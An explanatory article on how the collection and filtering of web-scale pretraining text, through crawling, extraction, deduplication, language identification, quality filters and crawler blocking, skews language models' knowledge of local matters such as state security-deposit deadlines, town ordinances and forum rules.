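# How biases in web-scale training text affect language models' answers to local and community questions

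## How a language model is trained, and what a community-specific decision requires

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get most of their information about the world from text that developers collect from the web. That text covers some countries, groups and levels of government far more fully than others. Yet people ask the models about matters that vary by state, town or online forum, such as what a landlord owes a departing tenant, whether a post breaks a group's rules, or where a new clinic should go. Errors can arise at several stages, from collecting the text to generating the reply, and finding the source of an error requires some knowledge of how developers build these models.

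### From web pages to a chatbot

A language model first learns from a pretraining corpus, a very large collection of text taken mostly from the web. One main source is Common Crawl, a nonprofit that regularly archives billions of web pages. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, describes how developers clean this material and add computer code, digitised books, academic papers and Wikipedia. Companies usually keep the detailed mixture private. Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its first Olmo models, is one of the few public corpora. It contains three trillion tokens, 85.3% of them from Common Crawl.

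Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. An algorithm builds the list of possible tokens, typically 50,000 to 200,000, based on how often strings of characters occur, so common words get their own tokens and rare words are split into pieces. Barolo lists institutional names, specialised terms and non-English text among the material on which this splitting lowers performance. The name of a small municipality will often be split into several tokens, while "California" is a single token, so frequency already matters before the model starts learning.

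A language model learns by predicting the next token, assigning a probability to every token that could follow the text so far. The training program checks which token did come next in the real text and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, so that this token would have received a higher probability. Training minimises the average of −log P(next token | preceding tokens), called the cross-entropy. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, stresses that this makes the model an approximation to the distribution of human text, and a good one exactly to the extent that it matches that distribution.

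In training, the probabilities that a model gives to 14, 21 and 30 after the words "the landlord must return the deposit within" come to reflect how often each number followed such words in the corpus. The most frequent number tends to become the model's answer when a prompt doesn't specify a place. Training can also teach the model which number applies in which place. If a page names Texas in its first line, the model can use that line to predict "30" better. If only the page's web address indicated Texas, and the developers discarded the address, the model learns the number from that page without learning which state it applies to.

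Developers call this first, long phase pretraining, and its product a base model. A base model continues text, so it treats an instruction as a passage to complete, which is why the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as generally not yet suited to practical use. Post-training, which covers all later training, turns it into an assistant. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the complete process. The team trained the base model on up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining text and then on two much smaller, specialised collections. In post-training, the model learned first from example answers to imitate, then from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally through reinforcement learning, in which it produces answers and a reward strengthens the good ones. For the larger of the two models, training the base model took about 47 days and post-training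 about nine.

The difference in the amount of text is even greater. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts post-training for the Olmo 3 family at 45 billion tokens, under 1% of the pretraining total, and the proportion for another open model, SmolLM3, is even lower. A small amount of post-training can still change a model's behaviour a good deal, so these counts don't measure its influence. The phases also overlap. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the later part of base training, so even their base model was trained on more than ordinary web text.

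### What the parameters hold and what the prompt holds

A trained model can draw on two sources for an answer. The first is parametric knowledge, which is what it can state from its trained parameters, without documents or search. The second is the prompt, which is all the text that a user or program gives the model, including any pasted statute or pages found by a search engine. Finding documents and adding them to the prompt is called retrieval.

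Parametric knowledge stops at a cutoff date. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, but according to Barolo, its training data ended on 30 September 2024. A prompt can include an ordinance from yesterday. The prompt can also contradict the model's parametric knowledge, as in an example from *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) in which the prompt gives London as the capital of France. Models do not simply follow the prompt in these cases. *Task Matters* (2025) compared tasks that need different kinds of knowledge and found that, on all tasks that needed knowledge, every model did worse when the required answer contradicted its parametric knowledge. Pasting the correct local rule into the prompt therefore helps but does not guarantee that the model will follow it.

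Contradictions can also arise inside a model's parameters. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) describes a test set, DynamicQA, that sorts facts into those that are static, those that change over time and those that depend on viewpoint. Changing and disputed facts appear in the training data in several versions, and the resulting conflict can make a model's answers unstable. A landlord's deadline fits none of the three categories well, because it is settled in any one state on any one day but takes many values across the corpus. If a model doesn't associate each value with the right state, the values appear to contradict each other even though every page was right.

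### Three decisions that turn on local facts

A community-specific decision is one whose right answer depends on a particular community's law, norms or circumstances. Its local context is the set of facts that settle it. For example, a tenant who has moved out might ask how long the landlord may keep the deposit. A volunteer moderator on a gardening forum might have to decide whether a member's link to her own seed shop breaks the forum's ban on self-promotion, and a town official might have to compare two vacant plots for a clinic.

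| | Tenant's deposit | Forum post | Clinic site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The state, sometimes the city, and the type of tenancy | This forum, whatever similar forums do | The town, its districts, roads and bus routes |
| Date | The day the tenant left, and the law in force then | The version of the rules on the day of the post | Present population and services, and those expected when the clinic opens |
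| Governing text | The statute and the lease | The forum's posted rules and the host platform's terms | Zoning code, health regulations, the town's budget |
| Norms | What passes for ordinary wear | How moderators have applied the ban before | Which residents' needs come first |
| Authority | The landlord at first, then a court | The moderators, within the platform's limits | The council or health authority |

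The tenant's question usually has one correct answer once these facts are known. The moderator's answer is less fixed, because forums can apply the same rule differently. Two forums can post the same sentence about self-promotion, yet one removes every link while the other allows a link from any member who also answers questions. A model given only that sentence cannot determine which practice a forum follows. For the clinic, the written rules exclude some plots and leave the choice among the rest to people who must weigh travel time against cost, or one district's claims against another's. A model's answer can get every local fact right and still bias that choice.

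### The deposit question

The tenant's question, "How long can my landlord keep my deposit after I move out?", will be the running example because it is the easiest to check.

According to the California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*, a landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out to return the whole deposit, or to return what is left of it with an itemised list of deductions. If repairs are unfinished for a good reason, the landlord can send an estimate first, but must send the receipts within 14 days of the work being done. A 2025 analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee gives the same 21-day limit and specifies calendar days.

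New York gives landlords 14 days to return a deposit. Under the statute on the New York State Senate's page *Deposits made by tenants of non-rent stabilized dwelling units*, a landlord who misses the deadline forfeits the right to keep any of the deposit. Texas allows 30 days from the day the tenant surrenders the home, but under the property code published by the Texas Legislature, the landlord need not return anything until the tenant has supplied a forwarding address in writing.

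The correct answer to the same tenant's question is therefore 21 days in California, 14 in New York and 30 in Texas. A New York landlord who relies on the Californian period and sends the itemised list on day 20 has already lost the right to deduct for a broken window, and a Texan tenant who relies on it and goes to court on day 22 has gone too early.

Naming the state is not always enough, because the rule can also depend on the type of home and the date. New York's 14-day rule dates from 2019 and at first covered only unregulated homes. The governor signed an extension to rent-regulated apartments on 16 October 2025, as O'Toole reports in *Security Deposit Return Requirements Expanded to Cover Rent-Regulated Tenants* (2025), and it took effect on 15 November, according to the New York State Assembly's *New Laws Taking Effect* (2025). The rule for rent-stabilised homes is now in a separate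 section, on the New York State Senate's page *Deposits made by tenants of rent stabilized dwelling units*. GPT-5's training data ended more than a year before the change, so its parameters could not contain it. Texas also changed its law in 2025 but kept its 30-day limit. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 2037* allows deposit notices by e-mail between parties who have already corresponded that way, but only under leases that began or renewed on or after 1 September 2025.

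Places also differ in when the deadline for returning a tenant's deposit starts. In England and Wales, the deposit is normally held in a government-approved scheme, and the British government's guidance, *Tenancy deposit protection*, requires its return within 10 days of the landlord and tenant agreeing on the amount. A model that correctly answered "10 days" but counted from the day the tenant moved out would still give the wrong deadline.

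### Two senses of bias

In the statistical sense, bias is a systematic departure from a stated target. Suppose a hundred tenants tell a model they live in Texas and ask it the deposit question. The model is unreliable but unbiased if its answers scatter evenly around the correct 30 days. If every answer is 21 days, the model is biased by nine days, and averaging more answers will not remove the error. In the social sense, bias is a pattern that disadvantages a group, for example, if renters in poor rural counties get wrong deadlines more often than renters in large cities.

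Navigli, Conia and Ross (2023), in *Biases in Large Language Models*, define data selection bias as the systematic error that results from the choice of training texts, whether developers are gathering documents or filtering them. They argue that most social bias in models starts with this choice and carries into what the models write, though later training data and the wording of prompts can add more. In their view, even a model trained on the entire web would show bias.

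Resnik gives a formal definition of bias that does not refer to harm. Let P(o) be the model's probabilities over outputs before it takes the input into account, and P(o | a) its probabilities given input a. Bias is then 1 / D(P(o | a) ‖ P(o)), where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the first distribution is from the second. If a model answers "21 days" whichever state the tenant names, the two distributions are identical, so the divergence is zero and the bias is infinite. The definition captures this insensitivity to input well, but it does not capture error. A model that gave Texans New York's figure of 14 days and New Yorkers Texas's figure of 30 would respond fully to its input and be wrong in both cases.

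Any measurement of bias therefore needs a stated target, and the choice of target can reverse the result. Suppose 60% of a corpus's pages about deposits concern California. Asked about deposits with no state named, a model gives California's deadline, "21 days", in 60 of 100 trials and other states' deadlines in the rest. The model shows no bias relative to the corpus, which it matches as next-token prediction trains it to do. It leans heavily towards California relative to where American tenants live. If the proper response is to ask which state the tenant lives in, the model failed all 100 trials.

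Identifying social bias also requires a norm about which information a decision may use. Resnik gives the example of a nurse, who works in healthcare, is likely to wear blue at work, and is likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. All three statements are statistically true, but it would be improper to guess at a party that the woman in a dress is the nurse. Resnik argues that pretraining offers no basis for separating the improper inference from the others, because all three are regularities in text. He concludes, as a deliberate provocation, that harmful bias is unavoidable in language models as now designed. This example isn't enough to support that larger claim, though the narrower point about pretraining is hard to dispute.

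### Three ways to fail

A wrong or unfair answer to a local question can come from three different faults, which call for different repairs.

The first is missing knowledge, where the model never learned the local fact. The training corpus may have contained only one copy of a town's rental ordinance, or none. Naming the town in the prompt does not help, because the model has no knowledge of the ordinance to recall, but supplying the ordinance may help.

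When knowledge is not tied to a place, the model has learned the fact but not where it applies. It can state New York's 14 days when a user asks for New York's rule, yet it answers "21 days" to a tenant who mentions only that she has just left an apartment in Buffalo. A single wrong reply isn't enough to tell this fault from missing knowledge. An evaluator has to ask a second question that names the jurisdiction. If the model then gives the right number, the fact was already in its parameters.

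A model's judgment can be skewed even when the prompt includes every relevant fact and makes clear which places are meant. Suppose the town official gives a model full descriptions of both plots, including costs, travel times and the number of residents within reach. The model might still recommend against the plot in the poorer district because of what its training text associates with such districts. To detect this bias, an investigator has to swap the district names, keep the descriptions the same, and check whether the recommendation changes.

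## What web-scale corpora contain and what they leave out

In pretraining, a model can learn a town's rental ordinance only if a copy of its text reached the corpus. Suppose a town of 8,000 people has a web page stating that landlords must pass an inspection before each new tenancy. The page could be lost during crawling, text extraction, language identification or deduplication, or it could survive without the town's name. Quality filters then remove much of the remaining text, but their effects differ enough from those of the earlier steps to need separate discussion.

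### From a town's website to the corpus

A crawler is a program that downloads a page, collects the links on it and adds them to a list of pages to fetch. The list grows faster than the crawler can work through it. Common Crawl's archive for October 2026 contains 2.16 billion pages, and the organization describes each monthly archive as a sample of the web. The February 2026 archive contains pages from 45.5 million hosts (single site names, such as www.example.org), while Common Crawl's map of links for that winter contains 288.6 million. Many of those hosts are surely dead or worthless, but the crawler still has to select which pages to fetch.

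Ostendorff (2026), in *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data*, explains that Common Crawl chooses mainly by harmonic centrality, a measure of how closely the rest of the web links to a host. For a host x it is

H(x) = Σ 1 / d(y, x),

where the sum runs over all other hosts y, and d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A host that links to x directly adds 1, a host two links away adds ½, and a host with no path to x adds nothing. A newspaper with direct links from 50,000 hosts gets 50,000 from those alone. The town's site may have direct links only from the county, the school district and a few businesses.

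Ostendorff, who works at the Common Crawl Foundation, simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the available pages. Choosing hosts in order of centrality roughly halved the number of top-level domains (the endings of site names, such as .com or .ke) compared with choosing hosts at random. Because many endings belong to countries, this is an indirect sign of geographic narrowing. The real crawl is less restricted than the simulation. By early 2024, Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the known pages on most hosts. Ostendorff estimates that it missed tens of millions of good pages, concentrated on a small share of hosts. "Good" here means that a classifier rated the text useful for pretraining, which doesn't measure its local value. For a small site that the crawler has already found, the greater risk is probably that no links lead to some of its pages, such as those that residents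 reach only through a search box.

After the download, extraction software separates the main text from menus, banners and footers, which can remove the information that shows what place a page is about. One ordinance in a collection of local law described below forbids direct sales "within the city" without a permit, but the sentence doesn't name the city. On a town's website, the name may appear only in the banner and in the address at the foot of the page. If the software removes both, and the developers also discard the web address, the model learns the rule without learning which town it applies to. This can happen because of how extraction works, but how often it does is a separate question. File format also matters. Common Crawl reports that its archives are mostly HTML web pages, with only a small percentage in other document formats, whereas towns often publish ordinances, budgets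 and council minutes as PDFs.

Language identification determines which corpus a page can enter. Since 2018, Common Crawl has used a detector that recognises 160 languages and assigns up to three to each page, according to Vaughan, an engineer at the Common Crawl Foundation. A page in a language that the detector doesn't recognise gets a wrong label or none. Even a correct label can exclude a page. For example, a developer who wants an English corpus will drop a town's Spanish notice about tenants' rights, though it concerns the same town and law as an English notice would.

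Deduplication removes repeated text, and its effect on local material depends on how developers apply it. FineWeb, a large open English corpus made from Common Crawl, has duplicates removed within each crawl but not between crawls. A collection of news articles drawn from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart has 118 million entries, and removing duplicates across the whole collection would leave 58 million. Common Crawl also revisits popular pages often to keep its copies fresh, so a well-known page on California's deposit rule can enter FineWeb many times, while a town page crawled once enters only once. Removing near-copies can also discard local rules, because towns often borrow an ordinance from a neighbour and change only the name and a few numbers. Software that treats the two texts as duplicates may keep only one town's version.

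### Languages

English accounts for 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl but only 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (Wilson, Mair and colleagues, 2026). Russian is next at 6.5% of pages, followed by German at 5.7%. Common Crawl accepts that English is overrepresented and in December 2024 began asking volunteers for addresses of sites in other languages.

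It is harder to establish whether Common Crawl has too much English relative to the web, as opposed to the world. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, found that 50.5% of pages on the million most visited sites were mainly in English, and that a sample of Common Crawl had much the same mix of languages. OBDILCI's *MECILDI V1 FIRST RUN ON TRANCO SERIES* (2026) gives 22% for a different list of a million popular sites, using a method meant to correct for a bias towards English in earlier counts. Common Crawl's share of English is slightly below the first figure and nearly twice the second. The second estimate is self-published and needs confirmation, but the two are too far apart to treat either as settled.

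Open corpora are also unevenly divided among languages. FineWeb has over 15 trillion tokens of English, from crawls between 2013 and 2025. FineWeb-2 covers other languages, in 1,868 language-script pairs. More than four fifths of their combined 30.9 billion documents are in English, partly because FineWeb keeps another copy of a page each time a new crawl captures it. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, lists FineWeb-2's documents as 13.3% Russian, 12.7% Mandarin Chinese, 9.4% German, 8.9% Spanish, 8.2% Japanese and 7.3% French. Those six languages make up about 60% of the documents, while Standard Arabic has 1.3%. *FineWeb2* (2025), the paper on the corpus, reports 496 million documents in German and 100 million in Indonesian, although Indonesia has more than three times Germany's population.

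Counting pages by language gives little information about which places they come from. French text can come from Quebec or Senegal, and a count of English pages does not separate Texas from New York.

### Countries

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues tried to measure the geography of C4, a cleaned English corpus that Google researchers had made from a single Common Crawl archive, by looking up where the servers hosting its pages were located. Servers in the United States hosted 51.3% of the pages. Servers in India hosted about 1.7%, although the country has tens of millions of English speakers. The often-repeated figure of 3.4% for India is easy to misread as its share of C4, but it is the number of Indian pages as a percentage of the number of US pages.

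These numbers are out of date, since C4 is old and small by current standards. The method was also always weak, because a server's location shows where a site rents computing power, which may not be where its text comes from. An Indian newspaper can rent a server in Virginia, and large sites keep copies in many countries and serve each reader from the nearest one. *FineWeb-CLaR* (Al Ghussin, Gavaller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an Egyptian recipe in Arabic that sits on a French company's server under a .com address.

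They tried a different method on all 30.9 billion documents of FineWeb and FineWeb-2, inferring each document's country from its web address and from what sampled pages on the same site declared about themselves. They then compared these labels with server locations for 1,000 addresses at each of four confidence levels. The two matched for 17% to 38% of addresses, and even at the highest confidence level they matched for only 21.9%. The labels are inferences too, so a single mismatch doesn't prove the server location wrong, but server location disagrees with the page's own clues too often to be a good guide to what the page is about.

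Even the better method identified a country for only 25.6% of documents. Endings such as .com don't indicate a country, and 55.4% of addresses in a Common Crawl archive from spring 2025 had generic endings like these. American sites use them heavily, which probably explains why the largest combination of language and country in the labels is English from Britain, with 1.33 billion documents. Treating the labelled documents as representative would wrongly suggest that Britain dominates the English web.

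Even with those limits, the labels show that some coverage is thin. Al Ghussin and colleagues sorted documents by cultural topic and world region, and every combination had at least 50 documents. An earlier version of their analysis found almost nothing for the Caribbean because it used only a small sample of the English text, and the gap disappeared when they used all of it. When they sorted by language and country instead of region, 9.6% of combinations had fewer than 50 documents. Chichewa from Malawi had 546 documents in total. Many documents also came from the same source. In 34% of the language-country groups, more than half of the documents came from a single domain, and in 83 groups all of them did, typically from a multilingual portal or a site full of machine translations. A model trained on thousands of documents labelled with a country can therefore learn mostly how one website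 writes.

They also found that documents from countries with a common language cover different topics. On a scale where 0 means an identical mix of topics, the Arabic documents from Egypt and Morocco were 0.079 apart, and the English documents from India and the United States were 0.071 apart. Two random halves of one country's documents were almost never more than 0.002 apart. The topic labels are crude (they matched human annotators' agreed choice in 22.4% of the cases checked), so the exact distances deserve little weight, but the differences between countries are much larger than those within one country.

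None of this is detailed enough for the deposit question. Even a perfect country label would put Austin and Buffalo in the same group, although their deposit deadlines differ.

### Local law in the United States

American city and county codes govern zoning, rental housing, business licences, noise and much else. They are public but among the hardest public texts to collect. *Freeing the Law with LOCUS* (Peskoff, Barrow and colleagues, June 2026) describes how the codes of 9,239 cities and counties, about seven million pages, were gathered. It reports that local ordinances are largely absent from existing machine-readable collections. Pile of Law, a large open legal corpus, has court opinions and other legal codes but no local law. None of the 162 legal reasoning tests in LegalBench involves a local ordinance.

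The first obstacle was finding the codes. Most cities and counties publish their codes through a handful of commercial vendors, but no central registry records which vendor hosts which code, and no vendor offers a complete machine-readable list of the places it serves. A team with a list of American counties can search for each county's code in turn, but a general crawler depends on links, so it finds a code only if a page it has already crawled links to it.

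Even after finding a code's home page, an ordinary crawler often can't collect the complete code. The vendors built their platforms for people who open a table of contents and read one section at a time, and the complete code is often available only as a PDF that the server assembles on request. A crawler requests addresses from a list, and the PDF has no address until a visitor presses a button to create it. Peskoff and colleagues wrote programs that operated a browser as a reader would, with separate instructions for each vendor, but some codes were still too large for the server to assemble.

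Crawling was also slow because some platforms required automated visitors to wait 15 seconds between requests, which allows 5,760 pages a day. If a vendor hosted 3,000 codes of 700 pages each, a crawler that kept to this delay would need a year to fetch them, and many of the ordinances would have changed by then. Anti-bot measures blocked some automated visitors. The team recovered what it could with targeted fixes and collected some codes by hand, which a crawler with billions of other pages to visit will not do.

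Getting access to the documents was expensive, but the team converted the page images to text for only about 30 cents per thousand pages, or roughly $2,100 for the whole collection.

Local text can easily lose its link to the place it came from. In one minor problem, downloaded files from different American towns overwrote or collided with each other because the towns shared a name. A corpus that kept "Springfield" but dropped the state would also confuse towns, and no error message would reveal it. Peskoff and colleagues also found that county codes have more about zoning, while city codes have more about nuisance and public order. This pattern changes in the Northeast, where towns control more of the land use. They advise developers to record whether a text came from a city or a county, because the same sentence can bind different people depending on which of them adopted it.

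All this is evidence of poor access, but it doesn't measure what closed corpora contain. OpenAI, Google or Anthropic could have licensed the codes or written the same kind of browser programs, and none of them publishes enough about its training text for an outsider to check. Parts of ordinances also reach the web by other routes, such as a newspaper's report on a new parking rule or a law firm's guide for landlords. Rules that someone found worth writing about are more likely to appear this way, and those are more often the rules of large cities.

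LOCUS may itself change what training corpora contain, since anyone can train on the 2.2 million passages of local law in its public release. For each county, the release includes either the county's code or that of its largest city, whichever is longer, so the inspection rule of our town of 8,000 would still be missing. The team offers the remaining 7,000 or so documents only to researchers who sign an agreement. Otherwise developers would probably add them to training corpora, and nobody could use them for a clean test of a model's knowledge of local law.

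### Private pages and blocked crawlers

A general web crawler doesn't log in, so it can't fetch posts in a private neighbourhood group, a newspaper's subscriber-only articles or a school's messages to parents. Much of what people know about their own community appears only in such places. The gardening forum's posted rules may be open to everyone, but a crawler can't fetch the removed posts and private discussions that show how the moderators apply them.

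Owners of public sites can also refuse crawlers, usually with a file called robots.txt that lists which crawlers may fetch which pages. Crawlers can ignore the file, but studies in 2025 found that those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl obeyed it. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti collected these files from the million most visited sites in September 2025. They also examined 3,668 news outlets that the website Media Bias/Fact Check had rated for political leaning and accuracy. The table shows the share of each group that blocked GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler for collecting training text.

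| Group of sites | Share that blocked GPTBot |
|---|---|
| 1,000 most visited | 25.2% |
| 100,000 most visited | 13.4% |
| 1 million most visited | 10.6% |
| News outlets, all | 34.2% |
| News outlets, high factual accuracy | 55.4% |
| News outlets, mixed accuracy | 8.4% |
| News outlets, low accuracy | 3.7% |
| News outlets, politically neutral | 58.0% |
| News outlets, left-leaning | 19.6% |
| News outlets, right-leaning | 4.1% |

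Of the million sites, 9.5% blocked Common Crawl's crawler. The study has no separate figures for local newspapers or town governments. Less popular sites block crawlers less often, so a small town's site is probably open to them, and if it is missing from a corpus, the obstacles already described are the more likely cause. A good regional newspaper, however, may well block crawlers, and it may be the only outlet that reports on the county's zoning board.

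The effect on finished corpora is visible but modest so far. Between FineWeb's first release for 2020 and one for 2025, the share of tokens from highly accurate news outlets fell from 0.46% to 0.26%. The paper also reports that the share from strongly partisan sites grew, but it gives inconsistent figures for the increase, so only the direction is usable. However, the share of FineWeb text that a classifier rated educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since.

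Blocking also makes a corpus outdated. More than 20% of the tokens gathered before 2024 for FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that developers selected for educational value, came from domains that now refuse Common Crawl. The corpus keeps old copies of their pages without receiving corrected versions, which is a particular problem for laws that apply only from or until a certain date. Developers also no longer have access to the same pages. The *Wall Street Journal* and *Le Monde*, among others, allow OpenAI's crawlers under licence but block those of its competitors, so two models can be trained on different information about a place because of a licensing contract.

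### State media

In languages with few websites, state media can supply a noticeable share of the available text. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb-2 for pages from outlets that governments own, fund or heavily influence. These outlets accounted for 17.8% of the pages in Uyghur, 8.3% in Turkmen, 7.8% in Belarusian and 6.8% in Khmer. Their share was only 1.0% in Russian and 0.2% in Chinese, which have far more text from other sources.

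State media includes both outlets whose editors answer to a government and editorially independent ones, like the BBC, so a high share of state media pages doesn't always mean propaganda. State media supplied 7.7% of the pages in Norwegian Nynorsk and 6.8% in Māori, and all of those pages came from independent broadcasters. In Belarusian, about 60% of the state media pages came from government-controlled outlets, and in Serbian nearly all did.

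These figures are shares of the text in a language, not of the text about a country. Many people in Belarus read and write in Russian, so what a model learns about Minsk also comes from Russian-language pages, which the 7.8% does not include. The relevant pool of text is different again when someone asks about a Belarusian town in English.

State media makes up only 0.2% to 0.6% of the English pages in each crawl, but controlled outlets' share of those state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025. These figures apply 2025 outlet labels to every year; with 2022 labels, the share rose from 33% to 82%. The researchers attribute the last jump, from late 2024, to publishers blocking crawlers. Pages from independent broadcasters fell several-fold, while controlled outlets stayed open to crawlers and kept publishing at much the same rate.

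The dataset covers only text that governments publish on the web, so India's state broadcasters, which work mainly through radio and television, barely appear in it.

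## How quality filters change whose writing remains

After crawling, extraction and deduplication, a page still has to pass the quality filters. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, measured how much of a random sample of Common Crawl text remains after two well-known sets of filters. Keeping only English text left 28.2% of the tokens. The full rules of RefinedWeb, an open English corpus, left 13%. The recipe for DCLM-Baseline, which adds deduplication and a classifier to those rules, left 2.1%. Most of the removed text is in other languages, or is spam, repeated boilerplate and product lists. The filters can also remove the town's page about rental inspections, which is none of these.

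### How a filter sorts pages

Rule-based filters select pages by counting features of their text. The rules that DeepMind wrote for its Gopher model limit page length, word length, repetition and symbols, and require at least two occurrences of common words such as "the", "of" and "with". These rules take little compute to run, and developers can see exactly why a page failed.

A reference-text classifier compares pages with examples of good writing. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual procedure. Developers choose a small reference collection, such as Wikipedia articles or well-written answers to questions, and draw an equal number of ordinary web pages. Software converts each document into a list of numbers that represents its content, and a simple statistical model learns to tell the two sets apart. The model then scores every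 page in the crawl from 0 to 1, estimating the probability that the page belongs to the reference collection. Developers choose what fraction of pages to keep and discard those with the lowest scores.

For a perfectly trained classifier, the score of a page x is

s(x) = p_ref(x) / (p_ref(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_ref(x) is the probability of such a page in the reference collection and p_web(x) its probability in the ordinary crawl. The ranking depends on the ratio of the two, so a page scores well if it is typical of the reference texts and also unusual for the web.

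Other filters use a language model to grade pages. For FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 450,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, according to the technical report *EngGPT2* (2026). Grading billions of pages this way would cost too much, so the developers trained a much smaller model to imitate the grades and ran it on the whole corpus. They kept pages that scored at least 3, which removed about 92% of FineWeb. Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 would have left 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, as *GneissWeb* (2025) reports.

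The form in which the town publishes its inspection rule could affect how filters treat it. A bare table of fees might fail the common-word rule. A short notice addressed to "you" would pass that rule but doesn't read like Wikipedia. A language model that grades for educational value might score both low and give a high score to an essay on why cities inspect rental homes, even if the essay never mentions this town.

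### How a small gap in scores changes a group's share

Suppose a crawl contains 90,000 pages from cities and 10,000 from small towns, so the towns supply 10%. Quality scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, but the towns' average is 0.3 standard deviations lower, a difference too small to notice from reading a few pages. The table shows the effect of three thresholds.

| Share of city pages that pass | City pages left | Small-town pages left | Small towns' share of the filtered corpus |
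|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 3,821 | 7.8% |
| 10% | 9,000 | 569 | 5.9% |
| 2% | 1,800 | 93 | 4.9% |

Filtering multiplies the ratio of town pages to city pages by the ratio of their pass rates. In the middle row, the ratio before filtering is 1 to 9. Town pages pass at 5.69% and city pages at 10%, so the new ratio is 0.569 to 9, and town pages make up 5.9% of what remains. For the same gap in average scores, a stricter filter reduces the towns' share more, because a high threshold falls in the thin upper end of both curves.

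For local facts, the number of pages left matters more than the towns' share of the remaining text. The strictest filter halves that share but leaves only 93 of the towns' 10,000 pages, so a rule that appeared on only one average town page has less than a 1% chance of reaching the model.

### Whose pages the older filters removed

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had described for GPT-3 in 2020, using Wikipedia, books, and web pages popular on Reddit as reference texts. They ran it on 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high school newspapers. These papers come from widely varying places but are similar in genre and writers' ages, and the team could match each school with census data.

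They then related the average scores of 968 schools to the schools' surroundings. With other factors held constant, a school in an entirely rural county scored 0.069 lower, on a 0-to-1 scale, than one in an entirely urban county. Scores rose by about 0.01 with each doubling of local home values, and by the same amount with each 17-percentage-point increase in the share of adults with a college degree. Together, these modest effects imply a gap of about 0.12 between a school in a rural county where 15% of adults have degrees and a typical home costs $100,000, and one in an urban county where the figures are 65% and $400,000. All the measured factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools, so many rural papers scored well.

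An article's subject affected its score more than the school's location did. In a sample of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 0.35 higher than those about food, while pieces about school and college scored slightly lower than the food pieces. A student who wrote about the national election therefore had a much better chance of being included in the corpus than one who wrote about the school's new timetable. Articles from reliable and unreliable news outlets received similar scores, so the scores had little to do with accuracy.

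Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) extended the question to 10.3 million websites in *AboutMe*. They used each site's "about" page to identify who ran it, their occupation and the site's country. They then put another page from the same site through ten filters, six for quality and four for detecting English. To compare filters that use different scales, they simulated removing roughly the lowest-scoring 10% of pages. If occupation made no difference, every occupation would lose about 10%. The rebuilt GPT-3 filter removed 33% of home inspectors' pages and 24% of realtors'. In a second simulation that kept only the top-scoring 10%, it kept 38% of news correspondents' pages.

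Home inspectors and realtors probably write more about local buildings and housing than correspondents do, so filtering out their pages removes local knowledge as well as certain people's writing. Gopher's rules removed only 19% of pages from legal sites, tied for the lowest rate of any topic, compared with 47% for women's fashion. A law firm's guide to security deposits was therefore likely to remain.

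Region mattered less than topic for most of the quality filters. Gopher's rules removed 26% of pages from Northern Europe and 31% from Eastern Asia. The English detectors' removal rates varied more by region. One of them, CLD2, was 2.4 times as likely to remove an English page from Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Many of the Asian pages mixed English with another language or contained names that the software took for foreign text. Contrary to expectation, individuals' pages survived more often than organisations', and a country's scores had no significant link to its GDP. The evidence that filters remove poorer people's writing is stronger for the school newspapers than for the web as a whole.

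### African American Language

African American Language is a variety of English that has its own grammar and is used by many African Americans. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched 12 open corpora for it with a classifier built from Twitter posts. They found it in 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2 (a lightly filtered corpus), 0.03% in FineWeb and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. FineWeb-Edu is the part of FineWeb that an educational filter kept, so the last two figures are close to a before-and-after comparison. They imply that the filter cut the share to about a thirtieth.

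C4 allows a cleaner comparison because it exists both with and without a filter that drops any page containing a word on a banned list. The paper's counts imply that this filter removed 37% of the documents labelled as African American Language and 8% of all documents.

The team also ran 16 automated filters on documents from RedPajama-v2. The classifier had labelled half of these documents as African American Language and half as mainstream white English, each with a probability of at least 0.8. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average.

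The classifier's errors make this result hard to interpret. Three annotators who speak African American Language checked a sample of labelled documents from C4. They found features of the language in 45% of documents that the classifier gave a probability between 0.5 and 0.6, but in only 23% of those above 0.9. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms and rappers' names. If the RedPajama-v2 documents were similar, most of those labelled African American Language were mislabelled, and a good filter should reject lists of search terms. The documents with that label were also about a third shorter, and both Gururangan and Lucy found that most filters score longer pages higher. A further test used conversations, tweets and song lyrics of known origin, and 11 of the 16 filters scored the conversations highest. This test had no comparison group of mainstream English,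 so it can't show whether the filters put African American Language at a disadvantage.

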